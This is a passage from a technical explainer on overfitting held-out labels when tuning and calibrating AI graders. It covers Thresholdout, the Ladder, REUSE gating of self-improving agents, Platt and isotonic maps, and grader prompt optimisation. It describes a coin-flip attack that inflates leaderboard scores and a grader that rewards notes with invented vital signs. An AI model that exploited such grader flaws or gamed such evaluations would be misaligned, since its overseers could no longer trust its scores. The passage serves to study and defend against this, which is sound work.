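After 50 random submissions, the majority vote appears to agree with the physicians about 66% of the time, and the best single random grader 61%. After 400 submissions, these figures rise to 87% and 65%, although the true rate is still 50% for both. Blum and Hardt prove that the majority vote's apparent advantage over 50% grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the advantage from choosing the best single grader grows only as about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

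An analyst can overfit held-out labels without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an ordinary analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin flip, so no classifier can do better than 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and wasn't negligible in either. The 500 with the strongest training correlations then voted on the label. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, because the analyst had used the held-out labels to check each attribute and then again for the final test. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also have used the same data to choose the attributes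 and to test the classifier.

One way to restore the guarantee is to count every candidate that the search could have reached. Suppose the company fixes its search procedure in advance, including any random choices. The next candidate then depends only on the feedback so far. If the feedback can take few forms, the search can reach few candidates, and the union bound can cover all of them. For 50 rounds with one candidate each, a 5% failure probability and a tolerance of 5 points, this gives:

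| Feedback after each candidate | Candidates the search could reach | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,520 |
| Yes or no, with at most two yeses | 20,875 | 2,730 |
| Yes or no, without limit | about $10^{15}$ | 7,670 |
| Exact agreement rate | about $10^{248}$ | 115,000 |

Compared with giving no feedback, restricting feedback to a rare "yes" requires less than twice as many labels, while giving exact scores requires 75 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and a normal search would do far less harm, but most methods for reusing held-out labels also reduce the number of labels needed by revealing less.

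### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, stands between the analyst and the held-out labels. The analyst can study the training labels freely but must send every question about the held-out ones to the algorithm. In the company's case, a question would be how often a candidate grader agrees with the physicians. Before the search begins, the company sets a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$. For each candidate, Thresholdout then does the following:

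1. It computes the candidate's agreement rate on the training labels and on the held-out labels.
2. It compares the gap between the two rates with $T$, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training rate. The analyst learns only that the two rates are close.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out rate with some noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
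5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a candidate agrees with 92% of the training labels and 90% of the held-out labels, the answer is 92% and the budget stays the same. A candidate that agrees with 97% of the training labels but only 81% of the held-out labels has overfitted the training labels, so the answer is near 81% and the budget falls by one.

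The noise hides the effect of any single label, a property called differential privacy, so an analyst can't tailor a candidate to individual labels. In the simulation with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

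The theoretical guarantee holds for a number of questions exponential in $n$, the number of held-out labels, as long as fewer than roughly $n^2$ candidates overfit. But its constants are so large that 50 questions, with a budget of one, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% failure probability, require about five million held-out labels. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend these constants for direct use, and their simulation used much less noise than the proof requires.

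Sampling error is a more basic problem with small held-out sets. With 50 labels and 80% agreement, the standard error is 5.7 points, so a candidate that hasn't overfitted at all would exceed a 4-point threshold about half the time, and the budget would soon run out. Raising the threshold to 15 points would avoid that, but Thresholdout could then overstate a grader's agreement by almost 15 points.

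### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, which only have to show the best result so far. It needs no separate training score. The company chooses a step size $\eta$, say 5 points, and the Ladder stores the best published agreement rate. If a new candidate's rate beats that by more than $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

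Suppose the published best is 80%. Testing a candidate that agrees on 83% of the labels returns a score of 80%, as does testing one that agrees on 60%, so the score doesn't distinguish a small gain from a large loss. A candidate that agrees on 87% gets a score of 85%, and the next one has to beat 90% to change the published best.

The proof counts possible histories, as in the table above. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times. A complete history of $t$ rounds only has to record when each rise happened and what the new score was, which takes at most $(1/\eta + 2)\log_2(4t/\eta)$ bits. Applying the union bound to every candidate in every such history gives an error that shrinks as

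$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

for $k$ candidates, if the company chooses $\eta$ well. No method can do better than about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if the candidates don't depend on earlier scores. For 50 candidates, a 5-point step and another 5 points for sampling error, the bound asks for about 37,000 labels. That is far fewer than the millions for Thresholdout, but hopeless for a company with 200.

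A second version of the Ladder chooses its own step size. It publishes a new score only if the candidate beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference, measured on the same labels. Suppose a candidate grader corrects 12 of the previous best's verdicts on 100 notes but gets 6 wrong that the previous best got right. Its 6-point gain exceeds the standard error of 4.2, so the Ladder publishes its score. If it corrects 10 and gets 7 newly wrong, its 3-point gain is below the standard error of 4.1, so the published score stays the same. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic, since it applies a fairly lenient test many times without correcting for repetition.

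They tested the Ladder against their own attack, using a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels. The competition company Kaggle published scores to five decimal places, and the attack produced a strongly inflated score under that system. The bias under the Ladder stayed about as small as one would expect from choosing the best of the random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition with 3,600 public labels. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences weren't statistically significant. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay mainly tested whether the Ladder does any harm.

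Two later papers make the Ladder less attractive for small label sets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder makes it overfit severely when there are few labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels required grows in proportion to the number of accounts that query the leaderboard. A company that runs ten searches in parallel, each with its own Ladder over the same labels, is like a competitor with ten accounts.

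### How many questions a set of labels can answer

Better algorithms won't remove every limit that adaptivity puts on reusing labels. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a decade of results showing that efficient algorithms that add random noise can accurately answer about $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ labels, and that no efficient algorithm can answer many more in general. It also proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any algorithm without randomness fail after roughly $n$ questions. Reporting the plain average uses no randomness, and the coin-flip attack already inflates it badly once the number of submissions is close to the number of labels.

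The $n^2$ rule gives only a growth rate, without constants, so 200 labels don't guarantee 40,000 safe questions. Thresholdout and the Ladder exceed the limit by releasing held-out results selectively. Thresholdout gives a held-out rate only when a candidate overfits, and the Ladder gives one only when a candidate clearly beats the previous best.

*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for cases where the analyst can sample inputs freely and only their labels are unknown. Those conditions fit the company fairly well, since it can generate as many notes as it likes and lacks only the physicians' verdicts. The number of labels required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it also grows with $1/\tau^4$, which is 160,000 for a tolerance $\tau$ of 5 points.

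### Accepting changes to self-improving agents

The same problem now arises in practice with self-improving agents, in which a language model repeatedly proposes changes to a system's prompt, code or tools and keeps the ones that score better on a benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called REUSE for deciding which changes to accept. It is designed so that, with 95% probability, every change accepted over the whole run is a real improvement.

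In each round, the model proposes up to $K$ candidates, and REUSE compares each of them with the current system on a fixed set of evaluation tasks. It counts only the tasks where one system succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it should win at most half of these on average. REUSE calculates the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many wins, and accepts the candidate only if that probability is tiny. The proposing model receives no information about the evaluation tasks except which candidate, if any, was accepted.

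How tiny the chance must be depends on how much the search could have learned. At round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes, each comparison receives an error allowance of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 in the experiments. The binomial coefficient counts the rounds in which the $p$ acceptances could have happened. $K^p$ counts which candidate could have won each time, and one further factor of $K$ covers the choice within the current round. The remaining terms keep the sum over all rounds and histories below $\alpha$. This is again a union bound over everything the search could have reached. Half of each allowance goes to the test, and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

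With eight candidates per round, the allowance for the test in the first round is 0.0008, so a candidate with no losses needs 11 wins to pass. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, the allowance is about one in a billion, and the same candidate would need 30 wins. A grader that agrees with physicians on 80 of 100 labels has only 20 errors left to correct, so a candidate can win at most 20 times against it. A perfect candidate could therefore replace this grader in the first round, but no candidate could replace it at the later stage.

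Sun, Zeng and colleagues tested REUSE with far more labels, which came from the dataset rather than an AI judge. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adjusted a program that predicts forest type from map data over 200 rounds. They counted a change as false if it did not improve the program's results on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Final gain in accuracy, 2,000 labels | False changes in 30 runs, 2,000 labels | Final gain, 10,000 labels | False changes in 30 runs, 10,000 labels |
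|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of the round, if it is a gain | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 |
| The same test, with 5% divided among 1,600 candidates | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 |

REUSE accepted no false changes and still matched the best final accuracy. The worst of the other rules accepted 89 false changes out of 429.

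REUSE had an advantage in the comparison because it screened candidates on 20,000 development examples with true labels before using the evaluation labels. A company short of physician labels wouldn't have a development set that large. The other rules gave the proposing model the development scores but didn't use them to screen candidates. In ten further runs with 2,000 evaluation labels, REUSE used those labels only about four times per run. A variant that tested one candidate in every round also made no false changes, but with 2,000 labels it accepted only one change per run on average.

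The false changes did little harm in this experiment. Keeping the best score of each round led to 75 of them, yet the final program was as accurate as the one from REUSE, and the reused labels overstated its gain by only 0.43 points. The table also does not show that adaptivity caused the errors, since the rule that divides 5% among 1,600 candidates ignores adaptivity and made no false changes either.

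### Fresh labels for each frozen candidate

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) uses fresh labels for every audit, which requires more labels than reusing them. The developer freezes the candidate, the system it will replace, the measure of success and the required improvement before anyone draws the audit sample. The candidate can't depend on labels that didn't exist when it was frozen, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, however the search arrived at the candidate. If someone uses the audit result to revise the candidate, the revised version needs another fresh sample. Later audits must also pass stricter tests, since the error allowance for audit number $j$ shrinks in proportion to $1/j^2$.

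The rule also covers audits that rely on a proxy. If an automated grader scores the audit sample, a candidate might pass because the grader overrates it. Lonkar therefore requires the developer to compare the grader with a trusted reference, such as a panel of experts, on a second fresh sample for each candidate. In a simulation, about half the candidates improved the true score by 0.25 and the rest lowered it by 0.10, while the grader overrated all of them by 0.25. Audits without the second sample accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while audits with it accepted no harmful ones.

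The full procedure needed a lot of data, though. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it accepted only 66% of the good candidates, and it needed 20,000 to accept all of them. The simulation involved no real agent. In its simplest form, the rule requires the company to pay for new held-out labels before it tests a second grader.

### Why benchmarks overfit less than the theory allows

Machine learning's standard benchmarks have remained useful even though researchers have tuned models on the same test sets for years, which suggests that the worst case is not typical. In the best-known check, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell significantly on the new images, but the models kept almost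 exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

That pattern is hard to explain by overfitting to the test set, which should have made later gains shrink on new data. Recht and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to slightly harder images. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), likewise found that the best models had a larger advantage on its new test set. Sun, Zeng and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues as further evidence that reuse does less harm than the theory allows. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) provides similar evidence, reporting that scores on the public and hidden labels generally move in parallel over a competition, though both vary considerably.

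One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who look at a test score only to see whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. They ignore most of the information that an attacker would exploit.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test another explanation for the lack of overfitting, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. One AI agent searched for good models with repeated access to a validation set. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the training data and an extremely short prompt. A short prompt can't encode the quirks of individual validation labels, so whatever it transmits should also work on new data. When the researchers deliberately made the first agent overfit, short prompts no longer reproduced its results. They also ran searches in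 which the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit per attempt. They conclude that short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting.

This evidence is directly relevant to automated search, but it's doubtful how well it applies to sets of 100 or 200 labels. The image benchmarks have test sets of at least 10,000 images. With 10,000 labels and 80% accuracy, the best of 50 equally good models appears only 0.9 points better than it is, so these benchmarks couldn't have shown the 9-point inflation possible with 100 labels. The models' ranking was also easier to preserve, because years of research had produced differences much larger than the sampling error. Two versions of a grader's prompt may differ by 2 or 3 points, which is too little to detect with 100 labels, even if the labels have never been used before.

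Short descriptions give little formal protection with 100 labels either. At a 5% failure probability and a tolerance of 20 points, the union bound covers about 75 candidates, or roughly six bits of description. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 16 bits. Ordinary instructions need fewer bits than random words because they are more predictable, but a useful grading prompt would still need many times more than six.

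In the forest-type experiment, the search that kept the best score of each round overstated its final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 labels and 0.15 with 10,000. If the error keeps growing with the inverse square root of the number of labels, it would be about 2 points with 100. This estimate is rough, because 100 labels is far below 2,000 and a search with so few would probably accept many more bad changes. Still, it suggests that an ordinary search over a small set of labels behaves much more like picking the candidate with the luckiest score than like the coin-flip attack. If so, limiting the feedback would help the company less than trying fewer candidates and keeping 50 labels out of the search.

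## Fitting a numerical correction to the proxy score

The simplest way to use 100 calibration labels is to leave the grader as it is and fit a map, a formula that turns its scores into better estimates of how likely physicians are to accept a note. A map with one or two constants is hard to overfit and can calibrate the scores. But most of these maps can't change which of several notes scores highest, so they help more with interpreting the scores than with training on them.

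### Shifts, temperature and Platt scaling

The simplest map is a constant shift. If the grader's scores average 0.70 on the labelled notes and physicians accepted 60% of them, the company subtracts 0.10 from every score. This corrects the average, but a note that scored 0.05 gets −0.05, which can't be a probability.

Temperature scaling avoids this by working with log-odds, $\text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$. It divides the log-odds by a constant $T$ and converts the result back into a probability. A $T$ above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 never moves, so temperature scaling can't correct a grader that is too lenient across the board. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced for an older type of classifier called a support vector machine, adds a second constant for that purpose:

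$$p = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\big).$$

| Map | Constants to fit | 0.1 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of −0.10 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Temperature, $T = 2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Platt, $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$ | 2 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Platt's original version used the raw score instead of the log-odds. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, recommends a transformation such as the logit when the scores are already probabilities. It also warns that Platt scaling can produce only one family of S-shaped curves, and so can make calibration worse when the true relationship has another shape.

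The company chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximize the probability of the physicians' verdicts. With few labels, every accepted note may happen to outscore every rejected one, in which case the best $a$ is infinite. Platt prevented this by softening the labels. With $N_+$ accepted and $N_-$ rejected notes, the target is $\frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}$ instead of 1 for accepted notes and $\frac{1}{N_- + 2}$ instead of 0 for rejected ones. For 60 accepted and 40 rejected notes, the targets are 0.984 and 0.024.

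### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of acceptance. Among the maps from score to probability that satisfy this, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds that map by sorting the notes by score, using each label as the first estimate for its note, and averaging neighbours wherever a lower score has a higher estimate.

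Suppose physicians have labelled six notes:

| Score | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average the second and third | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average the fifth and sixth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average the last three | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Averaging the fifth and sixth notes creates a new violation, because the fourth note now has a higher estimate than both of them. The algorithm therefore averages all three, giving each an estimate of 2/3 because physicians had accepted two of them. The estimates now never fall as the score rises, so the algorithm stops. Averaging doesn't change the sum of the estimates, so they have the same mean as the labels, 0.5.

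The estimate of 0 for a score of 0.20 rests on a single rejected note. No labelled note scores above 0.90, and the usual convention is to extend the last value. A note that scores 0.98 would then get 0.67, the same as one that scores 0.60. The Platt map in the earlier table would keep rising and give the 0.98 note 0.81, also without supporting labels. The choice matters because training pushes scores upwards, possibly past the highest labelled one. With the flat extension, the policy gets no extra reward for exceeding that score, but once all the notes in a group are in the flat region, they tie and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

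### Cross-fitting and the number of labels

In the six-note example, physicians rejected the note that scored 0.90, and that label lowered the note's own estimate to 0.67. If the company leaves the note out and refits, the top block contains two accepted notes, so the omitted note's estimate becomes 1 and its squared error rises from 0.44 to 1.

Cross-fitting does this for every labelled output. The company divides its 100 notes into five groups of 20, keeping notes on the same consultation in the same group. For each group, it fits a map on the other 80 notes and uses that map to correct the group's scores. Every label is therefore used for both fitting and checking. For new notes, the company fits a final map on all 100. Causal Judge Evaluation, which a later section covers, also uses cross-fitting when it combines corrected scores with true labels.

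*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) compared the two main maps, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, using between 32 and 8,192 calibration examples. It applied them to the scores of boosted decision trees, a type of classifier, on eight problems with known answers. Even the smallest calibration sets improved the scores. Platt scaling had the lower error with fewer than about 2,000 examples, because isotonic regression overfitted. *Calibration of predicted probabilities*, a page in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, also advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 examples.

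Those thresholds come from ordinary classifiers, and a grader that gives only a few distinct scores might need fewer labels. Still, a company with 100 labels should start with Platt scaling. There is some direct evidence that such simple maps work on AI judges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a small number of human labels to fit a logistic regression to judges' rating probabilities, and the regression consistently beat the raw judges on accuracy, calibration error and log loss.

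### Why an increasing map leaves the winner unchanged

A map $g$ is strictly increasing if a higher score always gets a higher corrected score. A shift, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ all have this property. For any two outputs to the same prompt,

$$s_i > s_j \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s_i) > g(s_j).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling therefore picks the same output as before, no matter how many labels were used to fit the map. The grader's AUROC doesn't change either. If the grader scored the note with invented vital signs higher before the correction, it still does afterward.

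Isotonic regression is a partial exception because the flat stretches in its fitted curve give different proxy scores the same corrected score. It never reverses the order of two notes, but the note with the highest proxy score may end up tied with others, and the tie-break can then pick a different one.

As the first section showed, adding a constant to every score doesn't change GRPO's advantages. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof that also covers rescaling. Replacing every reward $r$ with $\alpha r + c$, where $\alpha > 0$, turns the group's mean $\mu$ into $\alpha\mu + c$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_r$ into $\alpha\sigma_r$, so the advantage is

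$$\frac{(\alpha r + c) - (\alpha\mu + c)}{\alpha\sigma_r} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma_r}.$$

Any strictly increasing map also leaves the advantages unchanged when a group contains only two distinct scores, because a straight line can always join two points.

Platt scaling bends the scores, so it does change the advantages, though not necessarily for the better. Here is its effect on the four notes from the first section, with the constants used above:

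| Note | Grader's score | Advantage | Corrected score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented vital signs) | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.65 | +1.48 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.48 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.38 | −0.52 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.28 | −1.21 |

The correction moves note A's score toward the physician's 0.1, but training now encourages the note more strongly. No strictly increasing map could make training discourage it, because note A would still have the highest score in its group, and the highest score is always above the mean.

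The steps of an isotonic map can have an even larger effect. *ViRA* (2026) considers twelve outputs with equal rewards and subtracts a small penalty from one of them. That output's advantage is $-\sqrt{11}$, or about −3.32, however small the penalty. Similarly, if one note falls just above a step in the map and the other eleven fall just below it, that note's advantage is about +3.32, even if the step is tiny and the raw scores are almost equal.

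Changing only the spacing between scores can still be useful. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced each output's reward with the share of 100 outputs from the starting policy, for the same prompt, that scored lower. They then applied an exponential curve that emphasised the top of this range. Neither step changes the order of outputs within a prompt. They trained a policy on the transformed rewards and kept the best of every four outputs it sampled. Its win rate against the starting model was up to 3 points higher than the best competing method's on a helpfulness task, and up to 8 points higher on summarisation. A larger AI model judged the wins, and its verdicts matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. The method uses no true labels, so the company can't use it to find out whether its grader prefers the wrong notes.

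### Adding features of the output

To change the order, a correction needs information that the score doesn't contain. The simplest way to add it is to extend Platt scaling with another measurement, such as length:

$$p = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b + c \cdot \text{length}\big).$$

Suppose the company measures length in hundreds of words and the fit gives $a = 1$, $b = 1.5$ and $c = -0.4$. A 500-word note that scored 0.8 gets a corrected score of 0.71, while a 300-word note that scored 0.7 gets 0.76 and now ranks higher.

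To change the order of outputs to the same prompt, the feature must differ between them. Whether a consultation is routine or complex is the same for every note about it, so adding it to the formula shifts those notes' log-odds equally and doesn't change their order. Fitting a separate map for each type of consultation can change the order. In the earlier example of a calibrated grader that ranked notes backwards, physicians accepted 80% of routine notes that scored 0.73 and 90% of those that scored 0.27. A Platt map fitted to routine notes alone would have $a = -0.41$, which reverses the order. Isotonic regression would give both scores 0.81, because it can't slope downwards.

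But each extra map needs its own labels. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), a paper on calibrating AI judges, lists fitting several tasks or rubrics jointly with a single method as an open problem.

### Removing length bias

Reward models often favour long answers. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential early correction that removed this preference without new labels. They treat a reward as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length, estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length, and then subtract it. For instance, if answers of around 2,000 characters average 1.5 points more than answers of around 1,000, each longer answer loses 1.5 points relative to the shorter ones.

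This length correction works only if the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero, whatever their lengths. That would be a bad assumption for clinical notes, where a complete note is usually longer than one that leaves out the follow-up plan.

They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They fitted each curve to the same 5,970 answers, without using the labels. With a fixed penalty per character added, accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. The curve alone reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02.

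They also used the corrected rewards to train two language models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest corrected rewards formed the pair for that prompt. Compared with training on the original rewards, the win rate rose by about 9.5 points for one model and 7 for the other. GPT-4 was the reference judge, and the win rate was adjusted for length, so the measure penalised the same bias that the method removes. The fixed penalty alone, a much simpler correction, achieved most of the gain. In one setup, the win rate was 41.0% with the original rewards, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with the fitted curve.

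### CHARM and Chatbot Arena ratings

Without labels, a correction can't separate a bias from a real difference in quality. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates them using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. For example, a model rated 100 points below its opponent should win 36% of comparisons.

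Several reward models overrated a small model called Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. To correct this, Zhu and colleagues had it and a reference model, GPT-4o mini, answer 20,000 prompts. They looked for a constant $\Delta$ to add to the small model's scores so that its average predicted win rate matched the one from the ratings:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(s_i^{\text{Gemma}} + \Delta - s_i^{\text{GPT}}\big) = P_{\text{Elo}}.$$

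The shifted scores then decided which answer in each pair counted as better, and the reward model was retrained on those pairs. Retraining is essential because all the outputs in policy training come from one policy, so a constant correction for that policy would cancel out. The reward model instead has to learn which features of the text made it overrate the small model's answers.

They tested five reward models on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark of paired answers, and accuracy rose by 0.74 points on average. The largest gain was 1.6 points, for a model that went from 69.9% to 71.5%. Retraining that model on pairs labelled with its uncorrected scores brought it only to 70.0%, so the correction probably produced most of its gain. But three of the five models became less accurate on the benchmark's hardest comparisons.

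This correction gets all its human information from the gap between two ratings. That leaves little to overfit, but every answer from the overrated model gets the same adjustment, whether or not the reward model overrated that answer. Zhu and colleagues leave training a policy on the corrected reward models to future work.

### Calibrating several judges together

A second judge can also change the order, since it may prefer a different note. The common practice is to keep the most accurate judges and discard the rest. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping the weak ones. If judges err independently and judge $k$ is right with probability $p_k$, the best combination adds up their votes with weights

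$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1 - p_k}.$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. A judge that is right 30% of the time is just as useful, because its weight of −0.85 reverses its votes. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds nothing. If the company knew every judge's accuracy, adding a judge could never make the best combination worse.

Li tested this on four benchmarks with known answers and panels of 38 to 174 judges, fitting the weights and a three-constant map on half of the comparisons and testing on the other half. On RewardBench 2, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. (Log loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the right answer.)

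These figures are doubtful. On JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks, the map raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%, although its only input was the share of votes. That would require the vote share to separate the two kinds of answer perfectly. More likely, nearly all the labels were the same, for instance because the data always coded the right answer as 1. A map that always predicted 1 would then look almost perfect, and the comparison would provide little evidence about whether weak judges help. Li did not train a policy on the combined scores.

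*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) studied what happens when the company has to estimate the judges' reliability from few labels. The study used seven judges and four benchmarks, with separate labels for ordering the judges, fitting the combination, choosing between combinations and testing the final choice. One approach gave each judge a weight or averaged their scores. The other used a table with an estimate for every pattern of verdicts, which can capture any interaction between judges. But seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns, more than the company has calibration labels.

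The simpler combinations had a lower squared error than the table in 16 of 20 tests, and in 11 of the 20 the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended jointly on six judges' verdicts, where its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover all the verdict patterns. These experiments did not include training a policy either.

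With 100 labels, the company would do better to fit one weight for each of only a few judges. These weights can lower the panel's score for notes with invented vital signs only if at least one judge scores those notes differently from good ones. If every judge scores the two kinds of notes the same, the company has to change the judges' criteria.

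## Rewriting an automated grader's instructions to match labelled examples

The company's grader overrates notes with invented vital signs because its instructions tell it to reward documented vital signs. No increasing map of its scores can fix that, but adding one sentence to the instructions might: "Give credit for a vital sign only if the transcript mentions it." Developers now often leave such edits to a second language model, the optimiser. It reads the cases where the grader disagrees with the labels, proposes new wording, and keeps that wording if it makes the grader agree with the labels more often. This fits the instructions to the company's calibration set, just as the company fitted the two constants of a Platt map.

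An edit to the grader's instructions can generalise from very few labels, because the grader can already identify vital signs in a transcript. (A later section describes edits based on only eight labelled notes.) But an edit can also overfit by describing details that apply only to the labelled notes.

### How instructions memorise cases

Suppose a physician rejected a note about an elderly patient with gout because it left out a drug allergy. The optimiser could add a rule to reject all notes that omit an allergy, or only those about elderly patients with gout. Either rule would correct the grader's verdict on that note, so the calibration set can't show which is better.

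Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, give a similar example from counting problems. "List each item before counting" applies to every problem, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" applies to very few. Optimisers tend to add narrow rules as they run, which makes the prompt longer and less useful on new kinds of input. Fu and colleagues define the waste in a prompt $p$ as

$$I(p) = (\text{length of } p \text{ in tokens}) \times (1 - \bar{s}),$$

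where $\bar{s}$ is the average relevance of the prompt's rules to the inputs it might meet, from 0 to 1. Anyone can count tokens, but nobody can measure $\bar{s}$ directly. Their method therefore only asks a language model whether the latest edit made the rules narrower.

Another way to measure a prompt's capacity is by how improbable its text is. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, which works like the description lengths in the section on overfitting. But this probability depends on the model's context. "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes 57 bits to describe with no context, and 39 bits if the context already says that the prompt is for detecting hate speech. Both are well above the roughly six bits that 100 labels covered at a tolerance of 20 points.

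The measure still favoured the prompt with the lower test error in their experiment, which used online comments with hate-speech labels. A search for accuracy alone produced a long question about "hatred or prejudice towards a specific group" that takes 120 bits. It was wrong on 8.7% of the training comments and 14.1% of the test comments, barely better than the handwritten question's test error of 14.5%. A search that also penalised improbable prompts found "Is this hate speech?", which takes 25 bits. It was wrong on 13.1% of the training comments and 11.2% of the test comments.

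Counting the rules in a prompt doesn't measure its capacity, because the effect of each rule depends on the others. In an essay-grading example from *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same edit raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% in one version of a rubric and lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% in another. The edit corrected 41 scores and spoiled 10 in the first version, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 in the second. These counts are more useful to an optimiser than the change in accuracy, since a small gain can hide many new errors.

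### AutoRefine

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuning loop that Meta uses for judges of AI-written code changes. The loop needs no hand labelling because the software workflow already shows whether a change passes its tests and whether engineers merge or abandon it.

In each round, the judge gives a verdict on about 125 training changes. A language model compares each wrong verdict and the judge's reasoning with the label, then proposes edits to the judge's instructions. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, which stops the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. A second call applies the edits under a length limit. After at most five rounds, the loop picks the version that does best on a separate validation set. Picking the best of so few candidates inflates its validation score only slightly.

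The loop measures agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

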